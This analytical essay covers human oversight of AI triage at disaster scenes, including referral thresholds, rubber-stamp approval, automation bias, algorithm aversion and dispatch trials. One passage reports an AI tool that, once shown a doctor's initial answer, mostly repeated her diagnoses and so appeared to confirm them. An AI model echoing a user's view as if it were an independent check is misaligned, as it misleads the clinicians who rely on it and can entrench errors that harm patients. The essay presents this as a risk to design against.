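Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the limit in general terms: the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Naito writes about patent offices, courts and journals, where submissions can keep growing, and does not apply the argument about growth to a fixed medical staff whose caseload the hospital controls. A disaster scene falls between these cases because the number of casualties is finite but nobody controls it, and robots can send a new report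 on each casualty every few minutes.

The service therefore has to set a safe default in advance for proposals that nobody answers, so that a casualty isn't left without a category because the medic was busy with a tourniquet. It could let an unanswered proposal take effect only if it raises the casualty's priority, and otherwise keep the old tag. A casualty with no tag yet would count as immediate, as SALT allows when a first responder cannot judge survival.

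This default fails when too many proposals go unanswered. If the medic reviews 15 of 54 new casualties and the other 39 all default to immediate, the red list is too long to be useful, and a woman bleeding to death may be thirtieth on it. A better fallback for a long queue is to keep the machine's ranking but mark every unreviewed tag as provisional, so the crew knows that nobody has checked it.

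### Which cases to refer

Reviewing fewer cases saves time only if they are the right ones, so the system has to show how uncertain it is. This also keeps responders from mistaking a guess for a measurement. Longo objects to single confidence scores because they combine different problems, such as a casualty who moved and a camera that could not see through blood or dirt. Unlike "72% confident", the message "Breathing rate unknown, face hidden" would tell the medic what to check. Experiments have tested whether such explanations improve decisions.

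If the software fails to detect uncertainty, as it did with the Penn team's video pulse readings, the display cannot show it. Rusiecki and colleagues leave the task of showing operators uncertainty to future work.

Given a usable estimate, the system can refer doubtful cases to a person and let the rest through. Let p be the chance that the machine is wrong about a casualty and L the harm if the error stands. Let r be the share of the machine's errors that the medic catches, and c the harm to other casualties from the time she spends looking. The expected harm is then:

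Without referral: p × L

With referral: p × (1 − r) × L + c

Referral is worthwhile when the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to:

p × r × L > c

The referral threshold is therefore p = c / (r × L). All the values below are illustrative.

| Situation | L | r | c | Refer if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible under-triage, short queue | 100 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.043 |
| Possible under-triage, long queue | 100 | 0.7 | 12 | 0.17 |
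| The same, with an exhausted medic | 100 | 0.35 | 12 | 0.34 |
| Possible over-triage, short queue | 10 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Proposed expectant tag, long queue | 1,000 | 0.7 | 12 | 0.017 |

The system refers a casualty with a 10% chance of being under-triaged to the medic when the queue is short but not when it is long. This is uncomfortable but correct on these assumptions, because other casualties need the same 20 seconds of her time. Even under pressure, the system sends her almost every proposal to place a casualty in the expectant category, because a mistake there would do so much harm.

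The rule assumes that the medic never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. If she did so for 2% of the machine's correct answers, and each error caused the same harm of 100, the first threshold would rise from 0.043 to about 0.07. The rule also treats c as fixed, although each referral lengthens the queue for the next. Software could recalculate c as reports arrive.

A triage program should refer morally sensitive decisions to the responder, as well as those where its predictions are uncertain. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) study software agents for firefighting that can make less morally sensitive decisions themselves and pass more sensitive ones to people. For example, a triage program might predict with near certainty that a man will die without the last ventilator and that the woman now using it has a poor prognosis, but it should still let the responder decide whether to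 move the ventilator.

L is a value judgement about how much worse it is to leave a bleeding woman until last than to send an ambulance for a broken wrist, so no amount of data will supply it. The US targets for everyday trauma care already include such a judgement, since they allow far more over-triage than under-triage. The service's medical leadership is better placed to set L, in advance and in public, with advice from field medics and potential patients. It should not be left to engineers to pick a convenient default or to a medic to invent a value at the scene. Longo argues that the people a system sorts should also be able to find out how it works and challenge it.

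Asking people for their values may not be enough. Van den Bosch and colleagues asked participants how age, sex, marital status and profession should affect triage, and found no relation between their answers and the decisions they then made. The researchers suspect the questions were too abstract. A service could instead show its medical leaders pairs of concrete errors, ask which is worse, and work out L from the answers.

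During an incident, the medical commander could still change c, for example when reinforcements arrive and review becomes cheaper.

### After a casualty has a tag

Scheduled reassessment, which a timer can prompt, protects casualties who get worse after the first look. But if robots reassess 54 people every ten minutes and the medic confirms every report, she has 18 minutes of work in each ten-minute cycle. She could keep up if the system sent her only the cases with important changes. Six such cases, for example, would take two minutes.

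Repeating a measurement with the same sensor can repeat the same mistake. A camera that missed blood under a coat is likely to miss it again, and the second report makes the first look more reliable than it is. Some rechecks should use a different sensor or a person's hands, particularly for casualties in the lower categories, where under-triage is hidden.

An override lets the medic replace the machine's tag with her own. It should take one step, because people under pressure tend to take the easier option. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a doctor who sees a harmless thyroid cyst that an AI tool has flagged as probable cancer. To overrule the tool, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and accept a legal risk. If a triage app requires a written reason to disagree but only a tap to agree, medics will often agree because it is easier.

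The app should therefore make the record automatically. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends storing the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that reviewers can count how often the tool turned a right answer into a wrong one. At a disaster scene the medic may have no first opinion to store, but the app can still save what the screen showed, how uncertain the proposal was and whether she had reached the casualty. Longo points out that a log that records only her approval makes her look responsible for an error she had no way to detect.

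An override can also be wrong, or become wrong. A medic might correctly lower a man's priority to delayed at noon, and he might start bleeding again ten minutes later. The software should alert her that his condition has changed, but it should not quietly reverse her decision.

A manual fallback is for when the radio link, batteries or software fails. Without one, medics could lose the list of casualties. Paper would be familiar to American military medics, who still rely on it for triage (DefenseScoop, 2026). But tags in five colours may be a poor fallback. *Triage in Action* found that in 93% of the military mass-casualty cases it reviewed, responders did not use formal tools with coloured tags and five categories. They preferred a simpler division, such as urgent and non-urgent. A fallback that uses a similarly simple division is more likely to work.

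Falling back on manual triage fails if medics have lost the skill through disuse, or if the paper and electronic records disagree once the link returns. Regular practice without the machine addresses the first problem. To address the second, the service needs a rule, such as having the latest hands-on assessment replace any earlier or remote one. Robots also need instructions for when they lose the link. They could keep searching and measuring, but leave existing tags unchanged until someone can see their reports.

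### The rubber-stamp objection

All of these safeguards depend on a person paying attention, and critics of human oversight doubt that this will happen. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argue that oversight in health care often becomes cursory approval under time pressure and serves mainly as symbolic reassurance. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention cannot also be the failsafe for software. Longo adds that the approver may be blamed for a failure that began elsewhere.

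These are mostly arguments rather than measurements, but Naito cites supporting evidence from research on patent examiners. Examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. A medic with six seconds for each proposal is under much greater time pressure than a patent examiner.

If the critics are right, r falls as the medic hurries. Under the referral rule, with L = 100 and c = 3, no case is worth referring once she catches fewer than 3% of the machine's errors, however doubtful the case is. Confirmation would then take 18 minutes and add almost nothing except a record that a human approved each tag. *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* (Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen) gives four conditions for real oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess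 its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. The hurried medic lacks the time, whatever her training. Under *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software security, an operator who cannot meet the framework's conditions should not be counted as oversight.

People can exercise control without approving each case, by setting thresholds, checking samples and handling exceptions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates real-time oversight from systemic and compliance oversight. In its example, a tool assesses job applicants. The person overseeing it in real time can ignore the tool and judge an applicant herself, while those responsible for the other two kinds of oversight can stop it altogether. In triage, the medic would overrule individual tags, and a medical commander who saw overrides accumulating could switch off automatic tagging for the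 whole scene.

This saves a lot of time, but it means delegating most of the tags. If 14 of the 54 casualties exceed the threshold, the medic reviews them in 4 minutes and 40 seconds. If each of the other 40 tags has a 5% chance of being wrong, about two will be wrong and nobody will review them. Checking all 40 would take another 13 minutes and 20 seconds and, with r at 0.7, would catch one or two of the errors. Whether that is worth it depends on what else she could do with the time. A service that chooses the threshold should say openly that it has accepted those errors.

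Sampling does little for the individual casualty. If two of the 40 are wrong and the medic checks ten at random, she has a 44% chance of finding at least one and about a 6% chance of finding both. Sampling is more useful for detecting a failing system, especially when a service combines samples from many exercises and incidents.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that organisations limit each reviewer's load, track how long they spend on each approval, and insert known errors to see how many they catch. It also suggests keeping some decisions for people so that they stay in practice. Inserting false casualties would be dangerous in a real disaster, but doing so in an exercise would let the service estimate r instead of guessing it. None of the works discussed here has measured r for medics with a queue of casualties waiting.

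Automatic checks on reviewers need careful design. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for coordinating tasks such as nursing-home placement, lowers the software's autonomy and sends work back to people when it detects near-misses or abnormal patterns of agreement. That suits office work that can wait until morning. At a disaster, the same response to hasty approvals would send even more cases to the medic who was already approving them too fast. The system should instead call for another reviewer, perhaps at a remote hospital, or fall back on provisional tags.

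The objection therefore rules out requiring the medic to confirm every decision at a crowded scene, but she can still confirm the few gravest ones. If the machine proposes classifying four of the 54 casualties as expectant, spending a full minute on each takes her only four minutes. She should also see those four in person if she can reach them.

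## When clinicians follow wrong advice or reject right advice

Human oversight improves triage only if the clinician sometimes disagrees with the system's advice and usually resolves the disagreement correctly. Counting how often clinicians follow right advice and ignore wrong advice does not measure this, because the count includes cases where they had already reached the same conclusion. For example, a medic who judges a patient "immediate" and then sees the same category on her screen has agreed with correct advice without relying on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used measures with this weakness.

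Ten others used a method that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The clinician answers first, then sees the machine's advice and may change her answer. Researchers calculate two measures from the cases where her first answer differed from the advice. A is the share of wrong first answers that clinicians change to the machine's right answer. B is the share of right first answers that they keep despite the machine's wrong advice.

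A low B is a sign of automation bias, and a low A can be a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A medic who always follows the machine's advice has an A of 1 and a B of 0, while one who never looks at it has an A of 0 and a B of 1.

### How A and B determine the team's accuracy

Suppose a medic and a machine both judge whether each of 800 casualties needs immediate treatment. The machine alone is right 85% of the time (a = 0.85) and the medic alone 75% (h = 0.75). She accepts the machine's advice in 60% of the cases where only the machine is right (A = 0.6) and rejects it in half of the cases where only she is right (B = 0.5).

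| Machine | Medic at first | Casualties | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 510 | 510 |
| Right | Wrong | 170 | 102 |
| Wrong | Right | 90 | 45 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Total | | 800 | 657 |

Adding the rows as shares of all casualties gives the general formula:

Team accuracy = a[h + (1 − h)A] + (1 − a)hB

The team gets 657 out of 800 right, or 0.82, which is better than the medic alone (600) but worse than the machine alone (680). If she resisted 90% of the wrong advice instead of half, the team would get 693 right, or 0.87.

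The team beats the machine only if the medic corrects more of its errors than she adds by rejecting its right answers:

(1 − a)hB > a(1 − h)(1 − A)

In this example, B must exceed 0.76 when A is 0.6. Even if wrong advice never misled her, she would have to accept at least 47% of the corrections. The same habits do more harm with a poor machine. The Penn robots detected severe bleeding about half the time, and with a = 0.5 the medic in the table would score 0.64 with advice, down from 0.75 alone.

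Research on people and AI in general fits this pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding people tended to lower performance where the AI was better, while adding AI tended to raise it where the people were better.

The formula assumes that the medic and the machine make errors independently, but in practice smoke or a thick coat may mislead both. Suppose both were wrong about 80 casualties instead of 30, while each one's overall accuracy stayed the same. The medic would then be right in only 40 of the cases the machine got wrong. Even with B at 0.9, the team would score 0.835, just below the machine.

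The formula also assumes that the team ends up right when the medic's first answer and the advice are both right, and wrong when both are wrong. The second assumption is reasonable with only two possible answers, since the advice gives the medic no reason to reconsider. With four or five categories, discussion may produce a new answer. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates. Teams found the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither the people nor the AI had it at first.

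A and B also affect which cases are worth referring to a medic. Under these assumptions, she catches h × B of the machine's errors, which is r in the referral rule. With B at 0.9, r is 0.68, close to the 0.7 in the earlier examples. But she would also overturn (1 − h)(1 − A), or 10%, of the machine's correct answers. If each error counts as 100 units of harm and each review as 3, referral is worthwhile only when the machine has more than about a 17% chance of being wrong. The threshold was 7% when she overturned only 2% of correct answers.

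### Experiments in trauma and intensive care

The experiment closest to disaster triage is in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025). Thirty-five clinicians trained in trauma care watched 12 simulated cases, each with a spoken report, a vital-signs monitor and a countdown clock, and decided which life-saving interventions each patient needed. In six cases, a simulated program gave recommendations about blood transfusion and brain surgery, and a quarter of these were deliberately wrong.

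These clinicians rejected most wrong advice, but also most right advice that contradicted an answer they had already chosen. Those who had chosen a wrong answer saw a correct recommendation 66 times and switched 15 times, so A was 0.23. Those who had chosen a right answer saw a wrong recommendation only 31 times, a small sample, and kept their answer 29 times, so B was 0.94.

Without help, participants were right about 56% of the time. The formula predicts 63% for the team, and participants scored 64% to 68%, depending on when they settled on an answer. The program alone would have scored 75%. Twelve participants said they ignored its recommendations. In about a third of decisions, participants had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

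Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by choosing doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. For each patient, the doctor then saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI tool. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

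The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would have either stopped or sought a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones. These figures resemble B and 1 − A but are not the same, because nobody knows the best dose for a patient with sepsis, and a doctor may have good reasons to reject a safe recommendation.

The downside of caution depends on how often the tool is wrong. If 5 in every 100 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who behaved this way would stop about 4 of them, but also 28 of the 95 safe ones. The unsafe doses were also meant to look wrong to most specialists, and a mistake is less obvious when a triage program labels a bleeding woman "delayed".

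Clinicians resisted wrong advice less well when they judged wounds from photographs. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), 223 doctors and nurses assessed whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound. A correct AI recommendation multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten, and a wrong one reduced accuracy to a similar degree. The overall benefit of the AI was unclear. Participants' stated trust in AI had no significant effect on their accuracy.

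### Military cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a suggestion, described as coming from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

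When the algorithm was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and background in AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap.

However, the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar.

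The paper reports algorithm aversion of 44% and 45% in the two groups. These figures do not give A, because the totals appear to include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change. The experiment gives some evidence that cadets resist wrong advice better, but it does not show how readily they accept a correction.

### A higher bar for algorithms

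People may reject an algorithm's advice because they think it is unreliable, or because they want more evidence before accepting it. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in two experiments. Participants looked for fractures in X-rays and received advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or a person. They took longer to answer when the advice was attributed to an algorithm.

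The researchers analysed the answers with an evidence accumulation model, which assumes that evidence builds up at some average rate and that the person decides when the total reaches a threshold. A slow decision may mean that the evidence is weak, which lowers the rate, or that the person is cautious, which raises the threshold. Researchers can tell the two apart by comparing the speed and accuracy of many answers.

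Participants had a higher threshold for algorithmic advice than for human advice, but the rate was the same. The threshold was higher whether the human advisers were described as laypeople or as expert radiologists. If the threshold rises by a fifth and the rate does not change, a decision takes roughly a fifth longer. A medic with thirty casualties may not have that time and could fall back on her own first answer, which would lower A.

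Evidence on algorithm aversion is mixed. *Do as AI say* (2021) found none among physicians, who often failed to dismiss wrong advice whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human. In *AI for Military Support*, Schneier (2026) quotes a military study that found strong aversion, especially when an attack might cause high collateral damage.

A low A does not prove that clinicians dislike algorithms, either. Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues, in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*, describe a general tendency to give other people's advice too little weight, which increases with confidence. The trauma clinicians might have been just as slow to accept a correction from a colleague.

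### What explanations change

In most experiments, explanations make clinicians more willing to accept advice but no better at rejecting errors, even though explanations are supposed to help them tell good advice from bad. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that in a study by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations affected A but had no significant effect on B.

Some explanations lower B. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that showed similar examples with explanations that listed the features behind the advice. Participants who saw examples had a higher A than those who saw only features, but their B was between 1% and 25% lower than that of participants who received no explanation.

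In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. They overrode wrong advice less often when the advice was split into separate parts for different kinds of data. A triage app that shows camera and radar findings separately might have the same problem, so its designers should test that display before medics use it.

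In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians when a model is deliberately biased. *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy* (Gotkine, 2023) reports that clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure more accurately with ordinary models and less accurately with biased ones. Explanations that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models.

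One possible reason is that clinicians do not consult explanations when they most need to. Festor and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 of the doctors in their study. The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but the share of those looks directed at the explanations did not increase. They also did not look more often at the patient's monitor or chart to check what was wrong.

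An explanation can help if it points to something the person can check. In the quiz tournament, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. A medic told "immediate, because there is blood under the left thigh" knows what to look for, unlike one told "immediate, because of the overall injury pattern." *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) found that explanations rarely helped people and AI together do better than either alone.

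The formula shows that a merely persuasive explanation, one that raises A and lowers B by the same amount, improves accuracy only if the machine is more accurate than the medic. Suppose the change is 0.1 and the medic is 75% accurate. Overall accuracy rises by one percentage point if the machine is 85% accurate, but falls by 1.5 points if it is 60% accurate. A service therefore needs to know how accurate both are before it makes the machine more convincing.

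### Showing confidence, or withholding advice

A confidence display helps only if the machine is right more often when it shows high confidence. This must hold in particular when the medic and the machine disagree, because the medic has to settle those cases. In the quiz tournament, when people and AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's confidence score was little better than chance. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI wrongly answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

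Kahn and colleagues tried a simpler display that described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for the extensively tested advisers (8.5% of the time against 4.6%), while the label made almost no difference among members of the public. The cadets therefore paid attention to the label, but this does not show that it improved their decisions, because the researchers chose at random whether each adviser was right. Raees and Papangelis list displays of AI uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

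A machine can also withhold doubtful advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Each clinician treated three hospital patients without AI and six with it. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the program withheld all its wrong predictions and a few right ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead.

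On these difficult decisions, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI. Wrong AI predictions reduced this to 50%. If nobody moved from a wrong answer to a right one, clinicians kept about 80% of their right answers (B ≈ 0.8). Withholding the predictions restored only part of the lost accuracy.

The clinicians, especially those who had not used AI in their practice before, also left more patients without a treatment they needed. Perhaps they took the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was unlikely, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

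If a triage system refers a doubtful case to a medic but leaves the casualty's bleeding status blank, the medic may take the blank as a sign that he is not bleeding and under-triage him. A message such as "Bleeding not assessed, check under coat" might reduce the risk because it gives the medic something to check, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test such a message.

### Answering before the machine does

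Clinicians can also be asked to commit to an answer before they see the advice. This gives them an opinion to defend, so they should reject more wrong advice, but they may also reject more right advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* cites earlier findings that people accept fewer recommendations after making an initial decision. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, which makes people think before accepting advice, among the measures that improved appropriate reliance.

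Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether 70 doctors diagnosed written cases better when they saw a customised GPT-4's opinion before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points.

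Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources. This improved on a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to a program that compared the doctor's reasoning with its own and criticised both. Neither group outscored the AI alone, which averaged 87%.

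The doctors who answered first also gave their answers to the AI, and this seems to have influenced it. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If a triage program has access to the medic's opinion, it may repeat her mistake and appear to confirm it. The software should store her answer without using it to produce the advice.

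A wrong answer is hard to correct once an AI has agreed with it. When one of a quiz team's two AI teammates agreed with the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct alternative 64.5% of the time. Two robots that report the same wrong triage category could have a similar effect on a medic, even if both made the mistake because they run the same software.

At a disaster scene, medics who must make their own judgement before seeing the machine's advice have to examine the casualty first, which loses most of the time the machine was meant to save. A service could require this only for the gravest decisions, such as proposals to class someone as expectant. For other casualties, the medic will usually see the machine's category before she sees the person. Few experiments have tested that order. In 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered before they saw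 the advice. The published values of A and B may therefore be a poor guide to how medics act when they see the machine's category first.

### Experience, time pressure and workload

Experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a suggested category displayed. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

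| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a service that checked only those cases would have missed how much the groups differed in other cases.

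Less experienced people may also gain more from good advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a study in which the most junior readers of X-rays improved most with AI. But in its own experiment, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases of pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung), so experienced doctors can need help too. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points for both students and participants overall.

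According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations from a language model raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study on skin disease that is probably the same one. A police officer sorting casualties with a triage app may be more like the laypeople than the physicians.

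Junior doctors in the intensive-care simulation made up for their inexperience by requesting a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors. As a result, juniors and seniors stopped or escalated about the same share of unsafe recommendations, 94% and 91%. A junior medic at a disaster could get a second opinion only if a senior colleague had time to give one.

Time pressure seems to affect how far people move towards wrong advice more than how often they follow it. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate 7% of the time. Under time pressure, this was no more common, but participants moved further towards the wrong advice.

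Researchers measure such shifts with the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees advice of 60% and settles on 55% has given the advice a weight of 0.75, because the estimate moved 15 of the 20 points toward it. The measure B records only whether someone kept a right answer, so it doesn't show how far the others moved. In triage, the size of that change may determine whether a medic moves a bleeding woman from immediate to delayed or all the way to minimal.

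*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also found that pathologists relied more on advice under time pressure, but that time pressure lowered their performance less when they had AI assistance than when they worked alone. A hurried medic might therefore perform better on average with AI assistance but still make worse mistakes when the advice is wrong.

There is less evidence on workload. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* says that high workload, complex tasks and limited time make automation bias more likely, but it is summarising older research. None of the experiments described here measured A and B while clinicians treated one casualty and received advice about another.

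### What written cases cannot show

In experiments that use written cases, clinicians are given the findings, but a medic in the field has to gather them, sometimes by feeling for a pulse in the dark. The conditions that make this difficult can also distort the machine's sensor readings. The medic and the machine are therefore likely to be wrong about the same patient more often than in an experiment, and the medic will catch fewer of the machine's mistakes.

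Written cases also always include a patient, so they cannot test whether a medic would search the end of a corridor after a drone has reported nobody there. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their aircraft task, which measured whether people followed wrong advice but not whether they failed to act when no advice came.

Most experiments use machines that are wrong unusually often, because researchers need enough errors to study. The trauma program gave wrong recommendations a quarter of the time, and the intensive-care tool gave unsafe ones a third of the time. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Medics who have seen a good triage program succeed hundreds of times may therefore be less alert to its next mistake than the experiments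 suggest, so it is important to study tools in daily use.

Participants in an online experiment also face no consequences. Several clinicians in the trauma experiment worried that ignoring a recommendation in practice could lead to legal trouble or make colleagues distrust them. One surgical trainee expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI in a real case. Such fears could make clinicians follow wrong advice more often and reject right advice less often, and an anonymous questionnaire would hardly reveal either change.

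The intensive-care simulation was more realistic, but it had no time pressure and few competing demands, and each doctor made only one decision per patient. In a real emergency, clinicians reassess patients and can correct an early mistake or make it worse.

Other people also influence these decisions. In one unsafe case per doctor, the researcher playing the nurse tried up to three times to persuade the doctor not to stop the recommendation. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave way and accepted the unsafe dose.

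## How trust changes when the tools are in daily use

An experiment usually ends after an hour or two, but a dispatcher may work with the same program for years. She sees some of its mistakes, hears what her colleagues think of it and occasionally finds out how a case ended. Any of this can change how much she relies on the program.

Few studies have followed triage tools in daily use. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies of AI in ambulance dispatch published since 2021. Eleven developed models and tested them on past records, but none of the eleven tested its model on data from elsewhere. Only two of the 18 were randomised trials. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested alerts in Copenhagen.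 Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested a Swedish program that ranks patients waiting for an ambulance. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, compared three US emergency departments before and after nurses began receiving advice from AI.

| | Blomberg and colleagues | Spangler and colleagues | Levin and colleagues |
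|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised by call; 654 confirmed arrests | Randomised by situation; 1,245 situations | Before and after; 170,723 visits |
| Model alone | Detected 85.0% of all arrests (dispatchers: 77.5%) | Chose the sickest patient 72.2% of the time | Accuracy not part of the analysis |
| Staff with the model | Recognised 93.1% of flagged arrests (90.5% without alerts) | Chose the sickest patient 68.3% of the time (62.5% without) | Put 35.4% of patients in the two least urgent levels (23.9% before) |
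| Patients | Survival not an outcome | Effect on health not measured | Median stay 292 minutes (311 before) |

### Why a good model changed little in Copenhagen

In cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping, and the patient's chances of survival fall with every minute without chest compressions. The dispatcher has to recognise the arrest from what the caller says, send help and talk the caller through compressions. The Copenhagen program analysed calls and recalculated the probability of an arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle at once.

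The trial included only calls that the model had flagged, which is why dispatchers recognised a much higher share of arrests in it than their overall 77.5%. Even with the alert suppressed, they recognised 304 of 336 arrests, so the model and the dispatchers mostly recognised the same ones, and an alert could have helped with only the other 32. The researchers had chosen the size of the trial to detect a gain of ten percentage points, but the gain could have been only 9.5 points even if dispatchers had followed every alert. The observed gain was 2.6 points. A rough calculation from the counts puts the true effect between a loss of two points and a gain of seven, so the trial does not show that the alerts were useless.

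They may also have missed the same cases. Lee and colleagues describe a later Danish study in which the program's misses often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers who reported normal breathing, and language barriers, any of which could also mislead a person.

The alerts did not make dispatchers faster either. On average an alert appeared about 1.4 minutes into the call, and dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds later. When the system suppressed the alert, they recognised it 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared. Dispatchers began chest compression instructions in 64.8% of calls with alerts and 61.9% without. Patients' hearts restarted in 31.8% of cases with alerts and 28.9% without. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

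One common explanation for such results is alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving too many, especially false ones. About 82% of the alerts in the trial were false, as one would expect for such a rare condition. *To explain or not to explain?* reports that cardiac arrest accounts for less than 1% of emergency calls in Copenhagen. Of every 1,000 calls in the trial period, about 7 were cardiac arrests. The model flagged 6 of them, along with 26 other calls. For half its alerts to be true, it would have had to cut the false alarms from 26 to 6 without missing any more arrests.

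But the system showed only 2,581 alerts in 16 months, or about five a day for the whole centre. Many of the false alerts were also reasonable. Dispatchers sent a full cardiac-arrest response to nearly two-thirds of the calls the model wrongly flagged, so these patients must often have sounded close to death.

A better explanation may be that dispatchers rarely learned anything new from the alerts. Only 22 of the 2,581 alerts (under 1%) concerned a confirmed arrest that the dispatcher went on to miss, and dispatchers would not have known which 22 unless someone told them afterwards.

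The program also gave dispatchers little help in judging an alert. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports that the program gave no reasons for its predictions, and Blomberg and colleagues regret not having trained the dispatchers more. Dispatchers also could not infer anything from the absence of an alert, because overloaded servers left a quarter of calls unprocessed and the trial hid about half of the alerts.

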